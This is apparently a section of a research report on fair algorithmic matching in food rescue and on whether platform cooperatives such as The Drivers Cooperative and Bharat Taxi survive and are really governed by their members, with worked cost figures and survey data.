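The most detailed study of aid allocation, *WeBuildAI* (2019), covers 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to places such as food pantries and shelters. Its dispatchers each handled over 100 donations on a busy day, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year designing a fairer rule for matching donations to recipients with 23 people: staff, volunteers, donors and employees of the recipient organisations.

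The method had four steps:

1. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in distance, poverty rate, size, time since the last donation and other factors.
2. Software learned a scoring rule from each person's answers. Participants could also write their own scores, and then chose whichever version fitted their views better.
3. For each donation, every person's rule ranked all the recipients. The software gave points by rank and added them up.
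4. A human dispatcher saw the top 12 and made the final choice.

The groups' votes had different weights, which participants proposed. On average, they gave staff 46%, recipients 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Suppose the groups rank three pantries, and each group's weight counts double for its first choice and once for its second. Staff rank a nearby pantry first and one in a poor district last, everyone else does the reverse, and a third pantry always comes second. The pantry in the poor district wins with 108 points, against 100 for the third pantry and 92 for the nearby one. If donors ranked the pantries as staff did, the nearby pantry would win with 114.

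The researchers tested the rule on records of 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality with the Gini index, on which 0 means that every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 means that one receives them all. According to *WeBuildAI*, the results were:

| | Human dispatchers | Jointly designed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations | 68 | 42 |
| Share going to the less-served half of recipients | About 5% | About 20% |
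| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

In the simulation, spreading donations more widely didn't make drives longer. Actual results could differ because dispatchers could overrule the list and volunteers could decline a trip.

A rule that picked recipients at random spread food even more equally than the jointly designed rule, with a Gini index of 32. Much of the gain in equality therefore came from no longer relying on dispatchers, who tended to remember places they had used recently. Participation may have had more effect on which areas got food, since the random rule didn't favour poorer ones. But experts could have added a weight for poverty without a year of meetings, and the study didn't compare the joint rule with one designed by experts alone.

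Through the process, staff also discovered that they had been using different criteria from one another, and that some volunteers minded long drives less than they had assumed. Most participants trusted the organisation more afterwards, but one volunteer trusted it less because she saw how little weight the staff gave to poverty and access to food. The people who ate the food took no part. Employees of the pantries and shelters spoke for them because, the researchers explained, 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for the recipients, who generally knew little about how the deliveries worked. A mutual aid network would have more trouble justifying that choice, because its recipients are supposed to help run it.

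### Newer food-matching systems

A later system has gone into daily use at Food Drop, a programme in Indiana that finds food banks for truckloads of food that shops have rejected. An employee used to match the loads to food banks by hand, and a few food banks got most of the food. Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma built the platform for the charity, launched it in April 2024 and describe it in *Automating Food Drop* (2024).

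The software compares only two food banks, the one nearest the driver's starting point and the one nearest the destination. It picks whichever has received less food per person served. If the first has received 20,000 pounds for 10,000 people and the second 4,000 pounds for 4,000 people, the load goes to the second, because it has received one pound per person and the first has received two. A food bank can refuse, and after five refusals a person takes over.

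Mertzanidis and colleagues prove that, under their rule, no driver travels more than three times the length of the shortest route that passes a food bank. In simulations for Indiana, drivers went 12% further on average, and the amounts per person became almost equal. The rule is easier to explain than 23 separate scoring models, and the code is public. But the researchers chose the rule for the charity, and drivers, food banks and people who needed food did not vote on it.

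Similar choices arise in food rescue. *Contextual Budget Bandit for Food Rescue Volunteer Engagement* (2025) examines which volunteers an app should notify about a delivery. In its data, a central district has 720 volunteers nearby and a north-western one has 85. Without a fairness requirement, most of the effort goes to the centre, where success is easier. Adding one shifts effort towards the suburbs. Someone has to decide how strong that requirement should be, just as drivers would have to decide on w. *RescueLens* (2025) uses a language model to sort feedback from food rescue volunteers and act on it. Volunteers can report problems this way but have no say over the matching rule.

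Charities have thus kept automating food matching, but there is less evidence that they have let more people design the rules. One exception is at the University of Texas at Austin, where a *Current Projects* page describes work with an international food rescue organisation to extend the WeBuildAI method to more places.

### Ownership, size or the people who join

Member-run groups seem to use gentler rules. The German collective refused live tracking, and several cooperatives have given up surge pricing or automatic deactivation. But company platforms also differ. Binns and colleagues cite a study in which couriers for Wolt, a food delivery company, found its management by algorithm less harsh than Uber's. Investors own both companies, so something other than member ownership must explain that difference.

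Small size could explain much of the rest. Fifteen people can phone one another about a late delivery, while a company with 7,000 couriers needs some automatic system. Who joins also matters, because riders who quit Deliveroo over its algorithms will probably vote against similar ones in any cooperative they join.

Researchers could separate the effect of ownership from that of size by comparing cooperatives with local companies that have about as many couriers and do the same work in similar cities. The United States has many small delivery platforms, and Liu and colleagues report that they often rent their software, mainly from two suppliers. Researchers could therefore compare cooperatives and companies that use the same software. They could record how each sets dispatch, pay and suspensions, and whether any setting changed after a vote. If the cooperatives mostly keep the supplier's default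 settings, member ownership has had little effect on the algorithm.

A company bought by its drivers would be even more useful, because many of the same people would work there before and after the sale. Suppose the average wait for an appeal falls from ten days to four after the sale, while at a similar company that keeps its owner it falls from ten to eight. If both would otherwise have followed the same trend, the change of ownership accounts for four days of the six-day drop.

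The effect of who joins is harder to isolate. A cooperative with more applicants than places could draw lots, and researchers could compare the winners' and losers' hourly earnings, time without work and penalties for refusing jobs over a year. Both groups would have wanted to join, so enthusiasm for cooperatives couldn't explain a difference in their results. The comparison would still combine the effects of ownership and small size, so it would work best in a cooperative about as large as the companies where the losers keep working.

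## Whether cooperatives can survive against large platforms

Drivers can vote on a dispatch rule only while their cooperative stays open and has trips to assign. Many platform cooperatives have closed, and the usual explanations are network effects, thin margins and a lack of capital. Two ride-hailing cooperatives have dealt with these problems very differently. The Drivers Cooperative in New York raised money from supporters and spent much of it on an app. A government ministry and large national institutions backed Bharat Taxi in India, which signed up hundreds of thousands of drivers within months.

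### How many drivers a platform needs

Passengers prefer the app with the shortest wait, and drivers prefer the one with the most trips. Each group attracts the other, so a new platform has to find both at once.

If free drivers wait at random points across a city, the average straight-line distance from a passenger to the nearest one is:

distance in km = 1 ÷ (2 × √(free drivers per km²))

In a city of 400 square kilometres where cars average 20 km an hour, this gives:

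| Free drivers | Average distance | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 km | 6 minutes |
| 100 | 1 km | 3 minutes |
| 400 | 500 m | 1.5 minutes |
| 1,600 | 250 m | 45 seconds |

Quadrupling the number of drivers halves the wait. Going from 25 drivers to 100 saves passengers three minutes, but going from 400 to 1,600 saves only 45 seconds. Actual waits would differ because real streets are less direct and drivers gather in busy areas, but the shrinking gain from adding drivers helps small platforms. A cooperative needs enough drivers free at the same time in the same city, but it doesn't need to match Uber's total, because drivers in other cities can't serve its passengers.

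Many drivers use two apps, so a cooperative can recruit them without asking them to give up Uber. But a driver with both apps open often takes the first offer, and the larger platform makes more offers. A cooperative can therefore have thousands of registered drivers and still be unable to find one for a passenger.

Companies can get through this stage by spending money on cheap fares for passengers and bonuses for drivers. Tortorici points out that Uber took 14 years to become profitable. Few drivers could afford to own a business that lost money for that long.

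### Thin margins and scarce capital

A cooperative that takes 15% of a $20 fare keeps $3. Suppose card charges, insurance and customer support use up $1 of that. The other $2 has to pay for everything that costs the same however many trips there are, such as software and office staff:

trips needed to break even = yearly fixed costs ÷ amount left from each trip

If fixed costs are $600,000 a year, the cooperative needs 300,000 trips to cover them, or about 820 a day. Raising the commission to 20% would leave $3 a trip, so it would need only 200,000. But drivers would earn $1 less per trip, and a low commission may be the main reason they joined.

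Until it reaches that number of trips, the cooperative needs outside money. Non-voting shares let it raise capital without giving up control, but they don't suit venture capitalists. Suppose an investor puts $1 million into each of ten young companies and nine of them fail. The tenth has to return $10 million for the investor to break even. If that $1 million were in cooperative shares paying 6%, it would return $60,000 a year, and the share price normally doesn't rise when the business does well. Investors may therefore turn down such shares because of the returns, not because they object to democracy at work.

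### What the survey of platform cooperatives found

Tortorici collected the best available figures on how platform cooperatives are doing. His survey went to about 245 organisations in 2024, and 86 replied, including the 27 active platform cooperatives. Their revenues in 2023 were mostly small:

| Revenue in 2023 | Number of cooperatives |
|---|---|
| Up to $50,000 | 14 |
| $50,001 to $100,000 | 3 |
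| $100,001 to $1 million | 4 |
| More than $1 million | 6 |

Of the six cooperatives that took in more than $1 million, two carried passengers. The other four sold stock media, web maps, video conferencing and cloud services, and blockchain development, none of which requires a worker to reach a customer within minutes. The four cooperatives that listed delivery as their main business, alone or combined with e-commerce, each took in $100,000 or less. There are too few cooperatives here to prove that one industry suits them better than another, but the pattern fits what we would expect from network effects.

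The survey also asked founders and managers to rank their three main challenges. A first choice counted for 0.99 points, a second for 0.66 and a third for 0.33, so a challenge that all 27 ranked first would have scored 26.73:

| Challenge | Score |
|---|---|
| Limited access to finance | 18.48 |
| Limited markets, scarce demand or little involvement of users and clients | 15.18 |
| Limited participation by members | 9.57 |
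| Problems with democratic participation and strategy | 3.96 |
| Management problems | 0.99 |

Fifteen of the 27 cooperatives ranked finance first. Fourteen had raised no more than $100,000 since they were founded, and only three had raised more than $1 million. Members and grants were among the main sources of funding. Venture capital scored 0.66 on a similar scale, equivalent to a single second choice.

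The top two challenges are hard to separate. A manager with few customers may blame this on a lack of money for marketing, and a lender may refuse the money because the cooperative has few customers. The low score for management problems is weak evidence that the cooperatives were well run, because managers often answered the questions themselves.

Eleven of the 27 had also run into legal barriers. One drivers' cooperative needed regulators to approve how its app measured distance and waiting time. A large company must also meet such requirements, but can spread the expense over far more trips.

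Tortorici also identified more than 60 organisations that had failed or become inactive. Comparing these with the 27 active ones suggests a failure rate of about 70%, but the survey can't support that figure. Nobody knows how many of the organisations that didn't reply were still trading, and the survey listed inactive ones only as a by-product, without counting every cooperative ever founded. Judging whether cooperatives fail unusually often would also require the failure rate of ordinary start-ups in the same industries.

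The sample has other limits. Tortorici drew it mainly from the Platform Cooperativism Consortium's directory, and thinks language may have affected who replied. Most respondents were in North America and Europe. New registrations among the 27 fell from five in 2021 to two in 2022 and one in 2023. Founders may have been losing interest, but the directory may also have been missing young cooperatives.

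### The rise of The Drivers Cooperative

In *The Blown Head Gasket Effect*, Tortorici (2026) gives a detailed account of one of the best-known platform cooperatives. He spent three months in New York in 2024, conducted 16 interviews and followed the cooperative's internal chats.

The Drivers Cooperative grew out of classes that Erik Forman, a labour organiser and licensed driver, taught for the Independent Drivers Guild from 2016. The Guild belongs to the Machinists Union, but critics regard it as a company union because it receives financial support from Uber. About two dozen drivers decided to build their own app. Forman founded the cooperative with Ken Lewis, an experienced driver, and Alissa Orlando, a former Uber manager in East Africa. Its first official ride, in 2020, took Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to vote, and she recommended the app to her 8 million followers. At the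 public launch in May 2021, hundreds of drivers received ownership certificates.

By 2022 the cooperative had recruited more than 9,000 drivers, and people had downloaded its app 40,000 times. Drivers completed 165,000 trips that year, and revenue grew twelvefold to $6.1 million. However, each recruited driver averaged only about 18 trips that year, so most must have earned their living elsewhere.

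The cooperative raised $300,000 from foundations and $1.6 million through crowdfunding. In 2022 it spent $600,000 on its app, mainly from grants. New York engineers typically charge $150 to $200 an hour, so $600,000 buys about 3,400 hours at the midpoint, less than two full-time engineers work in a year. The engineers had to build live matching, satellite tracking, route planning and a simple interface that passengers would compare with Uber's.

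### How the cooperative lost its app

The app couldn't handle shared rides, and drivers lost work because of its bugs. It also had no way to prove that a driver had completed a job, so brokers who subcontracted rides to the cooperative could withhold payment.

In December 2023 a driver wrote in an internal chat that engineering and maintenance cost nearly $50,000 a month. This is one person's figure, but it matches the $600,000 spent in 2022. Spread over different numbers of trips, it gives:

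| Trips a year | Engineering cost per trip |
|---|---|
| 66,000 (60% fewer than in 2022) | $9.09 |
| 165,000 (as in 2022) | $3.64 |
| 1,650,000 (ten times as many) | $0.36 |

If all of the 2022 revenue came from fares, the average fare was about $37, and a 15% commission on it would be $5.55. The app alone would have cost two-thirds of that commission. According to the driver, the cooperative had only about $50,000 a month left after paying drivers, so paying for the app left nothing for dispatchers or support staff. The driver warned that the cooperative would not survive if this continued.

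Drivers and engineers disagreed over the cost of software. Engineers wanted the going rate for their work, while drivers, who could earn roughly $20 to $40 an hour, didn't want the cooperative's money spent on software. The bylaws gave staff two seats on the board, and several drivers thought drivers should hold most of the power. The leaders also had ambitious goals on racial justice and climate change, while many drivers mainly wanted better pay and more reliable dispatch.

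Nine members of the operations and platform team sent a resignation letter in June 2022, and a second letter followed in May 2023. Forman left the board that October. He kept working on the software with engineers through a new company, and they fixed many of the bugs. The cooperative had abandoned the app it had paid for, and its former developers were now looking for other cooperatives to use it.

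When Tortorici tried to book a ride from the airport in New York in April 2024, the app was down because the cooperative had stopped paying for the Google services it relied on. That summer, three overworked full-time staff and a few volunteers kept the cooperative going. It advertised that it had recruited 12,000 drivers, but fewer than 50 drove full-time and about 50 more drove occasionally. Revenue had fallen by about 60% since 2022.

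The drivers who stayed mostly carried passengers for Access-A-Ride, the New York transit authority's service for people with disabilities. The cooperative worked as a subcontractor, used another firm's dispatch software, and was often paid late. But it could serve this market with a small fleet and didn't need thousands of passengers to open its app.

Tortorici compares the split to a blown head gasket, a failed seal between two parts of an engine. He argues that high development costs, conflicting interests and the pressure to move fast broke the trust between engineers and drivers. He prefers to call the outcome a defeat by stronger outside forces rather than a failure, but his own interviews make that distinction doubtful. Drivers told him the money was badly spent and developers were paid above the market rate, and managers admitted to a lack of transparency. Tortorici accepts that one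 case can't show whether outside pressure or internal mistakes mattered more.

The Drivers Cooperative is better evidence for Hansmann's warning about mixed ownership than Stocksy is, because two groups with very different wages had to divide money that was running out. Stocksy's artists and staff share an income that has lasted more than a decade.

New York also had a minimum pay rule for app-based drivers, which the New York Taxi Workers Alliance had helped to win. The rule gave rivals less room to undercut the cooperative by paying drivers badly. This helps with the wage competition that worried Sandoval, but it doesn't help cover the cost of an app.

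### Recovery, Colorado and new laws

Members of the New York cooperative elected a new board in September 2024. By September 2025, the latest date in Tortorici's account, the cooperative was still operating, using the app again and hoping to launch its own ride-hailing service. He describes the business as running smoothly but gives no new figures for trips or revenue, so it's unclear how far it had recovered.

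Drivers in Minneapolis began using the software to recruit in June 2024, and a Colorado cooperative adopted it a few months later. Minsun Ji, who founded the Colorado branch, said it had learned from New York's mistakes. It put more effort into careful bylaws and driver leadership, and an established non-profit, the Rocky Mountain Employee Ownership Center, helped it raise capital.

The Colorado cooperative also helped change the law. The state cut its registration fee for ride-hailing companies from $115,000 to $16,000. For a cooperative of 200 drivers, the fee fell from $575 to $80 per driver. The change also helps small companies, and it will last even if the cooperative closes.

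The gain in New York is smaller so far. The cooperative and its allies promoted a bill to help drivers switch to electric cars or move into other green jobs, and legislators introduced it in the state senate in May 2024. Forman considers the introduction a victory that the cooperative made possible, but drivers will get nothing unless the bill passes.

### Bharat Taxi and its registered drivers

Bharat Taxi had much stronger backers. Eight national cooperative institutions founded it, and the government officially launched it on 5 February 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *'Bharat Taxi Has 21.34 Lakh Users, 2.31 Lakh Drivers So Far'* (2026). The founders include the dairy group Amul, the fertiliser cooperative IFFCO and NABARD, a state-owned development bank. Drivers pay no commission. The government told parliament in July that they pay a subscription or usage fee for the technology,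 according to Prokerala's *7.97 lakh 'Sarathis' join govt's Bharat Taxi initiative* (2026).

Bharat Taxi grew from 231,000 registered drivers on 1 March to 848,000 in August, but rides have not kept up. Prokerala's *Bharat Taxi app registers 8.48 lakh drivers, facilitates 11,106 daily rides* (2026) gives the government's August figures, which come to one ride a day for every 76 registered drivers. If a full-time driver makes ten trips a day, 11,106 rides are enough work for about 1,100 people.

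The national ratio makes the service look emptier than it is where it operates. In July nearly half of the registered drivers were outside the three regions where Bharat Taxi had officially launched. Combining the July driver counts with the August rides gives a fairer comparison:

| Region | Registered drivers | Daily rides | Drivers per daily ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi and surroundings | 255,000 | 5,574 | 46 |
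| Gujarat | 101,000 | 3,817 | 26 |
| Maharashtra (Pune and Mumbai rides) | 71,095 | 829 | 86 |

Even in Gujarat, the average registered driver would get about one ride a month. Bharat Taxi had 4.4 million registered customers in August, but they rarely used it. At that month's rate, the average customer would take less than one ride a year.

By then, drivers had earned a total of ₹837 million through the platform, or less than ₹1,000 (about $11) per registered driver. But a small group clearly earns much more than the average. In March, according to the Lokmat Times, the government said Bharat Taxi had created work for nearly 20,000 drivers. That was about one in twelve of those registered at the start of the month.

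The newest figures, from Pune, also count registered drivers. *Bharat Taxi Launched In Pune* (Bhatkhande, 2026) reported nearly 32,000 there on 15 November. Two days later the company put the number in Pune and neighbouring Pimpri-Chinchwad at more than 60,000, up from around 35,000 (Shukla, 2026, *No More Fare Disputes In Pune?*). Even if the higher figure is right, it doesn't show how many trips those drivers get.

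A registered driver isn't necessarily an owner. According to PIB, the Indian government's press office, a driver must buy ₹500 of shares (less than $6) to get ownership rights. *'Bharat Taxi' Aims to Expand to 500 Cities Within Two Years* (2026) reported 700,000 driver-members "as shareholders" in June, close to the total number of registered drivers at the time. Nearly all of them may have bought shares, but it seems more likely that the report treated registration as ownership. The later government figures also count registered drivers. A separate count of shareholders would show how many people can vote.

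### Whether Bharat Taxi is autonomous

Autonomy is one of the International Cooperative Alliance's seven principles. A cooperative can accept outside money and still meet this principle, as long as its members keep control.

Drivers have had a contested election for two board seats. Thirteen candidates ran, and drivers from Delhi and Gujarat won, according to Indian Cooperative's *CEA clears Board elections of Sahakar Taxi Co-op*. But eight of the board's 11 seats are filled by representatives of the national institutions, and seven of those eight candidates were elected unopposed. At its first meeting, in October 2025, the board chose Amul's managing director as chairman, according to Rural Voice's *Bharat Taxi Holds First Board Meeting, Jayen Mehta Elected as Chairman*.

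It made sense for the founders to run Bharat Taxi before its official launch, but the arrangement looked much the same the following August. Two more people nominated by founding institutions joined the board unopposed, and an election authority under the Ministry of Cooperation approved the results (Jha 2026, *Bharat Taxi*). One of the two, Bipinbhai Patel, also heads the ruling party's cooperative wing in Gujarat, according to Indian Cooperative's *KRIBHCO Director Patel elected unopposed as CWC Director*.

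The minister, Amit Shah, has said that Bharat Taxi receives no government funding. It may receive no direct grants, but two of its founders, NABARD and the National Cooperative Development Corporation, belong to the state. Shah has also announced the cooperative's expansion targets, including more than 500 cities within two years. A board answerable mainly to drivers might prefer to find more passengers in Delhi first.

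Bharat Taxi is a cooperative in law, but its drivers don't yet control it. They have two of the 11 board seats, so they can argue for a different fee or dispatch rule but can't pass one on their own. Their position would be much stronger if their proportion of the seats rose as more drivers bought shares.

Bharat Taxi's sponsors also make it more likely to survive. Large institutions can support it for years while it looks for passengers, which The Drivers Cooperative could not ask of its crowdfunding supporters. The risk is that a future minister loses interest. Business Today (2026) reported Shah as saying that the aim is to offer an alternative to private platforms, not to replace them, so the government hasn't promised to maintain its political support until Bharat Taxi catches up with its rivals.

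### What driverless taxis would change

Ride-hailing cooperatives rely on human drivers. Companies such as Waymo already sell rides in driverless cars, and as these services spread, they will weaken this model.

A cooperative can now compete for drivers by offering better pay, but a company with a driverless fleet doesn't need to recruit drivers and may be able to charge less. If a $20 fare consists of $12 for the driver's time, $5 for the car and $3 for the platform, a company that replaces the $12 with $6 for driverless equipment, cleaning and remote support can charge $14. A cooperative would have to cut the driver's pay in half to match that price.

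A drivers' cooperative could buy driverless cars if a manufacturer would sell them, but it would need much more capital. Cooperatives now need little capital for vehicles because drivers usually bring their own cars, as Bharat Taxi requires its members to do. If driverless cars cost $100,000 each, a cooperative of 200 drivers would need $20 million to buy one per member. Most drivers don't have $100,000 to invest.

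Even if the drivers found the money, they could no longer base dividends on trips, because no member would be driving. They could divide the profit according to what each had invested, but they would then be ordinary investors with an unusually democratic board. Members with long careers ahead might still vote for this as the best protection available.

Once drivers no longer depend on the platform for work, passengers are the people most exposed to a dominant taxi company. Under Hansmann's theory, a passenger cooperative or a city-owned fleet might then make more sense than one owned by former drivers.

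Driving work that includes helping passengers should last longer. A passenger who uses a wheelchair, for example, may need someone to help them from the front door to the car and secure the chair. Cooperatives therefore have a good reason to specialise in services such as Access-A-Ride, though there is less of this work than ordinary taxi driving.

### Conditions that favour survival

Pre-booked trips are the most promising work for a small drivers' cooperative to start with. If a passenger books a trip to hospital the day before, it doesn't matter that the nearest driver is six minutes away. Contractors for Access-A-Ride handle more than 30,000 rides a day, so 1% of them would give a cooperative 300 daily trips. A public contract is also close to the assured customers that Luxemburg thought cooperatives needed. But experience in New York shows the danger of getting such a contract through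 a broker who pays late. A city that wants to help could contract with the cooperative directly and pay it promptly.

A cooperative also has a better chance if it doesn't pay for an entire app by itself. Suppose it has other fixed costs of $180,000 a year and each trip leaves $2:

| | Own app | Software shared by ten cooperatives |
|---|---|---|
| Software cost per cooperative | $600,000 | $60,000 |
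| Total fixed costs | $780,000 | $240,000 |
| Trips needed each day | 1,068 | 329 |

Sharing brings the target close to the 300 trips from the contract. CoopCycle shows that a federation can maintain common software with only two developers, although delivery riders can manage without some features that taxi passengers expect. Renting from a commercial supplier could be just as cheap, but members would give up much of their control over dispatch. AI coding tools may also make an app cheaper to build, but cooperatives would still need to attract passengers.

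A cooperative needs a firm right to keep using its software and someone who can run it, no matter who develops it. The Drivers Cooperative paid for its app but lost the use of it when the developers left. A written licence, a current copy of the code and a second engineer who knew the system would have made the split less damaging.

A cooperative that offers rides on demand should probably concentrate on one town or district until waits are short, then expand to the next. This is slower than opening in 500 cities and will frustrate drivers elsewhere who want to join, but it lets the cooperative match the number of drivers to the number of trips. A day with 300 trips would give 30 drivers ten trips each, but 300 drivers only one. Members may therefore have to choose between admitting every driver and giving existing members enough work to stay.

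## Whether members really govern, and whether digital tools help them

A cooperative that wins enough customers to survive usually needs more members to serve them, and many of those members may never take part in running it. This often leads to what researchers call degeneration, in which a cooperative gradually comes under the control of managers or a few members as it grows or ages. This can happen without any change to the bylaws, because all members can keep the right to vote even if only the same small group uses it.

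### The iron law of oligarchy

The sociologist Robert Michels described the process in 1911, after studying European socialist parties. As *Gigs of their own* summarises his argument, a growing organisation has to divide up its work, so it appoints specialised leaders. The leaders know more than ordinary members and become isolated from them, and eventually nobody checks their decisions. Michels called this an "iron law" because he expected it even in organisations founded to be democratic. Christiaens notes in *Plebeian Democracy in the Workplace* that people often cite this law against worker-owned platforms.

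Leaders don't have to be greedy for this to happen, because members also have reasons to stay away. Suppose a vote on fees is worth $500 a year to a driver who earns $20 an hour, and attending the meeting takes two hours. Attending costs $40 in lost earnings, and the driver's vote changes the result only if the other votes are tied. If every other voter is equally likely to go either way, the figures are:

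| Other voters | Chance of a tie | Expected gain from voting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.6% | $123 |
| 100 | 8.0% | $40 |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | $13 |

Attendance in this example would settle at about 100, whether the cooperative had 500 members or 10,000. People also vote out of loyalty or habit, and few votes are this close, so the calculation is only a rough guide. But it explains how a small core can come to govern without anyone excluding the rest.

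Later research found that not all cooperatives degenerate, and that degeneration can be reversed. *Gigs of their own* lists defences against it: restricting the hiring of workers who can't vote, teaching members how the cooperative works, and choosing representatives by lot. It also quotes the founder of the Mondragon cooperatives, who warned that members can ruin a democracy by failing to use their power.

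### How many members take part

Bunders (2024) tested whether platform cooperatives escape the pattern by surveying 418 members of four Italian cooperatives in early 2021 (*Silicon law of oligarchy*, also a chapter of *Gigs of their own*). The members are freelancers, such as stage technicians, coaches and programmers, who find many of their own clients but have employees' rights because the cooperative employs them. Each member has one vote at an annual assembly held by video, and the cooperatives often poll members online.

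The survey covered twelve kinds of decision. Bunders counted members as participating if they had an equal say in at least one of them, or if the cooperative took their opinion into account. Even by that generous standard, fewer than one in five took part:

| Type of decision | Members taking part |
|---|---|
| Strategic, such as changing the charter | 15.3% |
| Tactical, such as setting criteria for new members | 12.2% |
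| Operational, such as new safety procedures | 7.7% |
| Any of these | 19.1% |

The true figure is probably lower than 19.1%. The four cooperatives had 8,521 registered members, so the sample covers only about 5% of them, and people who answer a survey about their cooperative are likely to be more involved than the rest. The 19.1% is 80 people, who would make up just under 1% of the membership if nobody outside the sample took part. However, only about 900 members had worked through the cooperatives in the previous few months, and it is understandable if the others didn't attend meetings.

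Emotional attachment to the cooperative made the biggest difference to whether members took part. Bunders estimates that members with the lowest attachment score had a 2% chance of taking part, compared with 50% for those with the highest. Useful contacts in the cooperative, such as someone to chat with about what was going on, also made a difference. Members with none of the eleven kinds of contact listed had about a 10% chance of taking part, compared with 33% for those with all eleven. Education, digital skills and length of membership had no detectable effect.

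The size of the cooperative did not either, which is surprising because Michels's argument depends on growth. Bunders suggests that online meetings may make a large cooperative as easy to take part in as a small one. That could be right, but four cooperatives are far too few to settle it, and only ten of the responses came from the smallest. The survey also questioned people only once, so members' attachment and friendships may result from taking part rather than lead to it.

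Another chapter of *Gigs of their own* reports, from the same survey, that members were less committed when they thought the cooperative's priorities differed from their own, above all on pay, job security and protection against losing income. Having friends in the cooperative raised commitment but didn't cancel this effect. Together, the two chapters suggest how a cooperative could degenerate without anyone seizing power. A driver who thinks the cooperative gives pay too little priority might lose interest and stop voting, leaving the decisions to members who like its current priorities.

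### Why platform work makes it harder

Mannan and Pek (2023), in *Platform cooperatives and the dilemmas of platform worker-member participation*, interviewed one founder or senior leader at each of 21 platform cooperatives with between 3 and 34,500 members. The leaders reported more failures than successes. Some members ignored every invitation, a few did most of the work, and some questions never reached the members.

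Mannan and Pek trace much of this to platform work. Members often work for several platforms, so they have less time for any one of them and less reason to care how it is run. One media cooperative kept members out of some of its chat channels because they also wrote for its rivals. Members also seldom share a workplace, so they have little chance to discover that they have the same complaints. A bicycle-delivery cooperative was an exception, because its riders sat on the office sofa and chatted with the dispatcher before their shifts.

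Platform cooperatives have to divide limited money between growth and member democracy. The founder of one delivery cooperative wanted to hire someone to organise elections and involve members, but couldn't afford it. A ride-hailing founder admitted running the business like a start-up and doing only what cooperative law required. That service ran day and night, so some drivers had to miss every assembly to work. Low joining fees may also reduce participation, since members who have paid almost nothing can leave the governing to others.

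Seven of the cooperatives used software developed elsewhere, which limited what their members could decide. One had to accept its software provider's rule that at least half of the cooperative's workers be members. The rule protects workers by preventing those without a vote from becoming the majority, but the cooperative's members resented having it imposed on them.

Digital tools helped people take part in some cases. Cleaners joined video meetings through their earphones while they worked, and paused to speak. At a recycling platform, staff brought demands from a WhatsApp group to their weekly meeting and changed how they communicated as a result. The waste pickers who made those demands were not formally members, so people can sometimes influence a platform without a vote.

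All this evidence comes from leaders. A founder may describe members as apathetic when the members think voting changes nothing, and researchers can't tell which is true from interviews with founders.

### Groups without formal leaders

Doing without managers doesn't solve the problem. In the early 1970s Jo Freeman, an American feminist, argued in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* that a group without formal leaders still has leaders. They are usually friends who talk between meetings and arrive with their minds made up. Everyone else has trouble finding out how the group decides things, and can't vote the leaders out because nobody elected them. Freeman wanted more structure, with groups choosing people for particular tasks, holding them responsible, rotating the tasks and sharing information widely. Her argument applies especially well to mutual aid networks, because many of them have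 coordinators but no procedure for replacing them.

Honeypot, a cooperative of online sex workers and volunteer programmers, followed much of this advice. It had about 240 people on its chat server and was still building its platform when researchers studied it in 2022. *Organizational Democracy Revisited* (2026) describes six committees, each with an elected contact person. Members chose not to call these people directors. A general vote could overturn any committee's decision. One committee had two representatives from each marginalised group and could flag a proposal as harmful but not veto it.

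Even so, much depended on the founder. When she took time off for surgery, work she had been pushing along alone slowed. Honeypot also had no agreed way to suspend a member. Some people thought a general instruction to behave decently was enough, while others wanted a written code. The researchers interviewed only the founder and five administrators, although they checked those accounts against up to 1,600 chat messages.

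In HackerNoon's *The Tyranny of Structurelessness Is Killing DAOs, Says dOrg's Magenta Ceiba*, a member of the online collective dOrg credits its survival partly to a colleague whose job is to keep the group's communications in order. Few mutual aid groups could pay someone to do this, but their members could take turns.

### The dispute over Daemo's constitution

Daemo was an online marketplace for small paid tasks, developed at Stanford University as a fairer alternative to Amazon's Mechanical Turk. It set a minimum wage of $10 an hour and promised that workers would govern the platform together with requesters, the people who post the tasks and pay for them. An early version had a board of three elected workers, three requesters and one member of the development team. According to Whiting, Gamage and colleagues, in *Designing A Constitution for a Self-Governing Crowdsourcing Marketplace*,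 initial feedback was that the board was too bureaucratic and kept the platform from trying new ideas. The team replaced it with a written constitution, published by Daemo (2016), under which a change goes through these steps:

1. Anyone with an account posts an idea, and others comment and vote it up.
2. If a tenth of active members support the idea, volunteers turn it into an amendment.
3. The platform team, which builds and runs Daemo, checks whether the amendment is feasible. If the team thinks it isn't, the amendment can't go to a vote until its authors have revised it.
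4. Active workers and requesters vote for two weeks. The amendment needs a majority in each group.
5. The platform team carries out the change. If members say the team has misread the amendment, a jury of two workers, two requesters and two team members decides what it means.

Each of the three groups on the jury has one vote, so workers and requesters can together overrule the team. But the jury settles disputes about meaning, and the constitution gives members no comparable way to challenge the team's opinion in step 3 that a change is infeasible.

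Some former participants objected publicly that the researchers and leading developers still held the power. Mohammed Hashim Suliman, who had helped launch the project, told The Nation that people who talk about decentralisation usually mean the technology and overlook who holds positions and who can see information. Kristy Milland, an activist for Mechanical Turk workers, stopped collaborating with Daemo because she did not see workers deeply involved. Daemo's team replied that the critics had mischaracterised the constitution, and that the constitution and the system were still works in progress.

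The documents support the critics on the main point. Stanford Crowd Research Collective's *Governance Process* describes Daemo as jointly owned by the research collective, the workers and the requesters. But it lists the servers and the code repository as belonging to the collective, and the constitution gives workers no shares and no way to replace the platform team. Cooperative members who dislike how managers handle proposals can elect a new board, whereas Daemo's workers could only propose another amendment, which the same team would check.

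The team had a reasonable case for keeping technical control, since a platform that puts every design change to a vote may never improve. Stocksy's board also leaves such work to its staff. But there is little evidence of how the constitution worked in practice. Whiting and colleagues asked for comments before the public launch. Many of the 13 workers and 4 requesters who responded liked the jury, but they had only read the design and had not used the system.

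### Online proposals and voting

Online voting lets members take part in much less time. If the driver in the example could read a proposal and vote on a phone in 15 minutes instead of two hours, the value of the time spent would fall from $40 to $5, and voting would be worth it for the driver even with more than 6,000 other voters.

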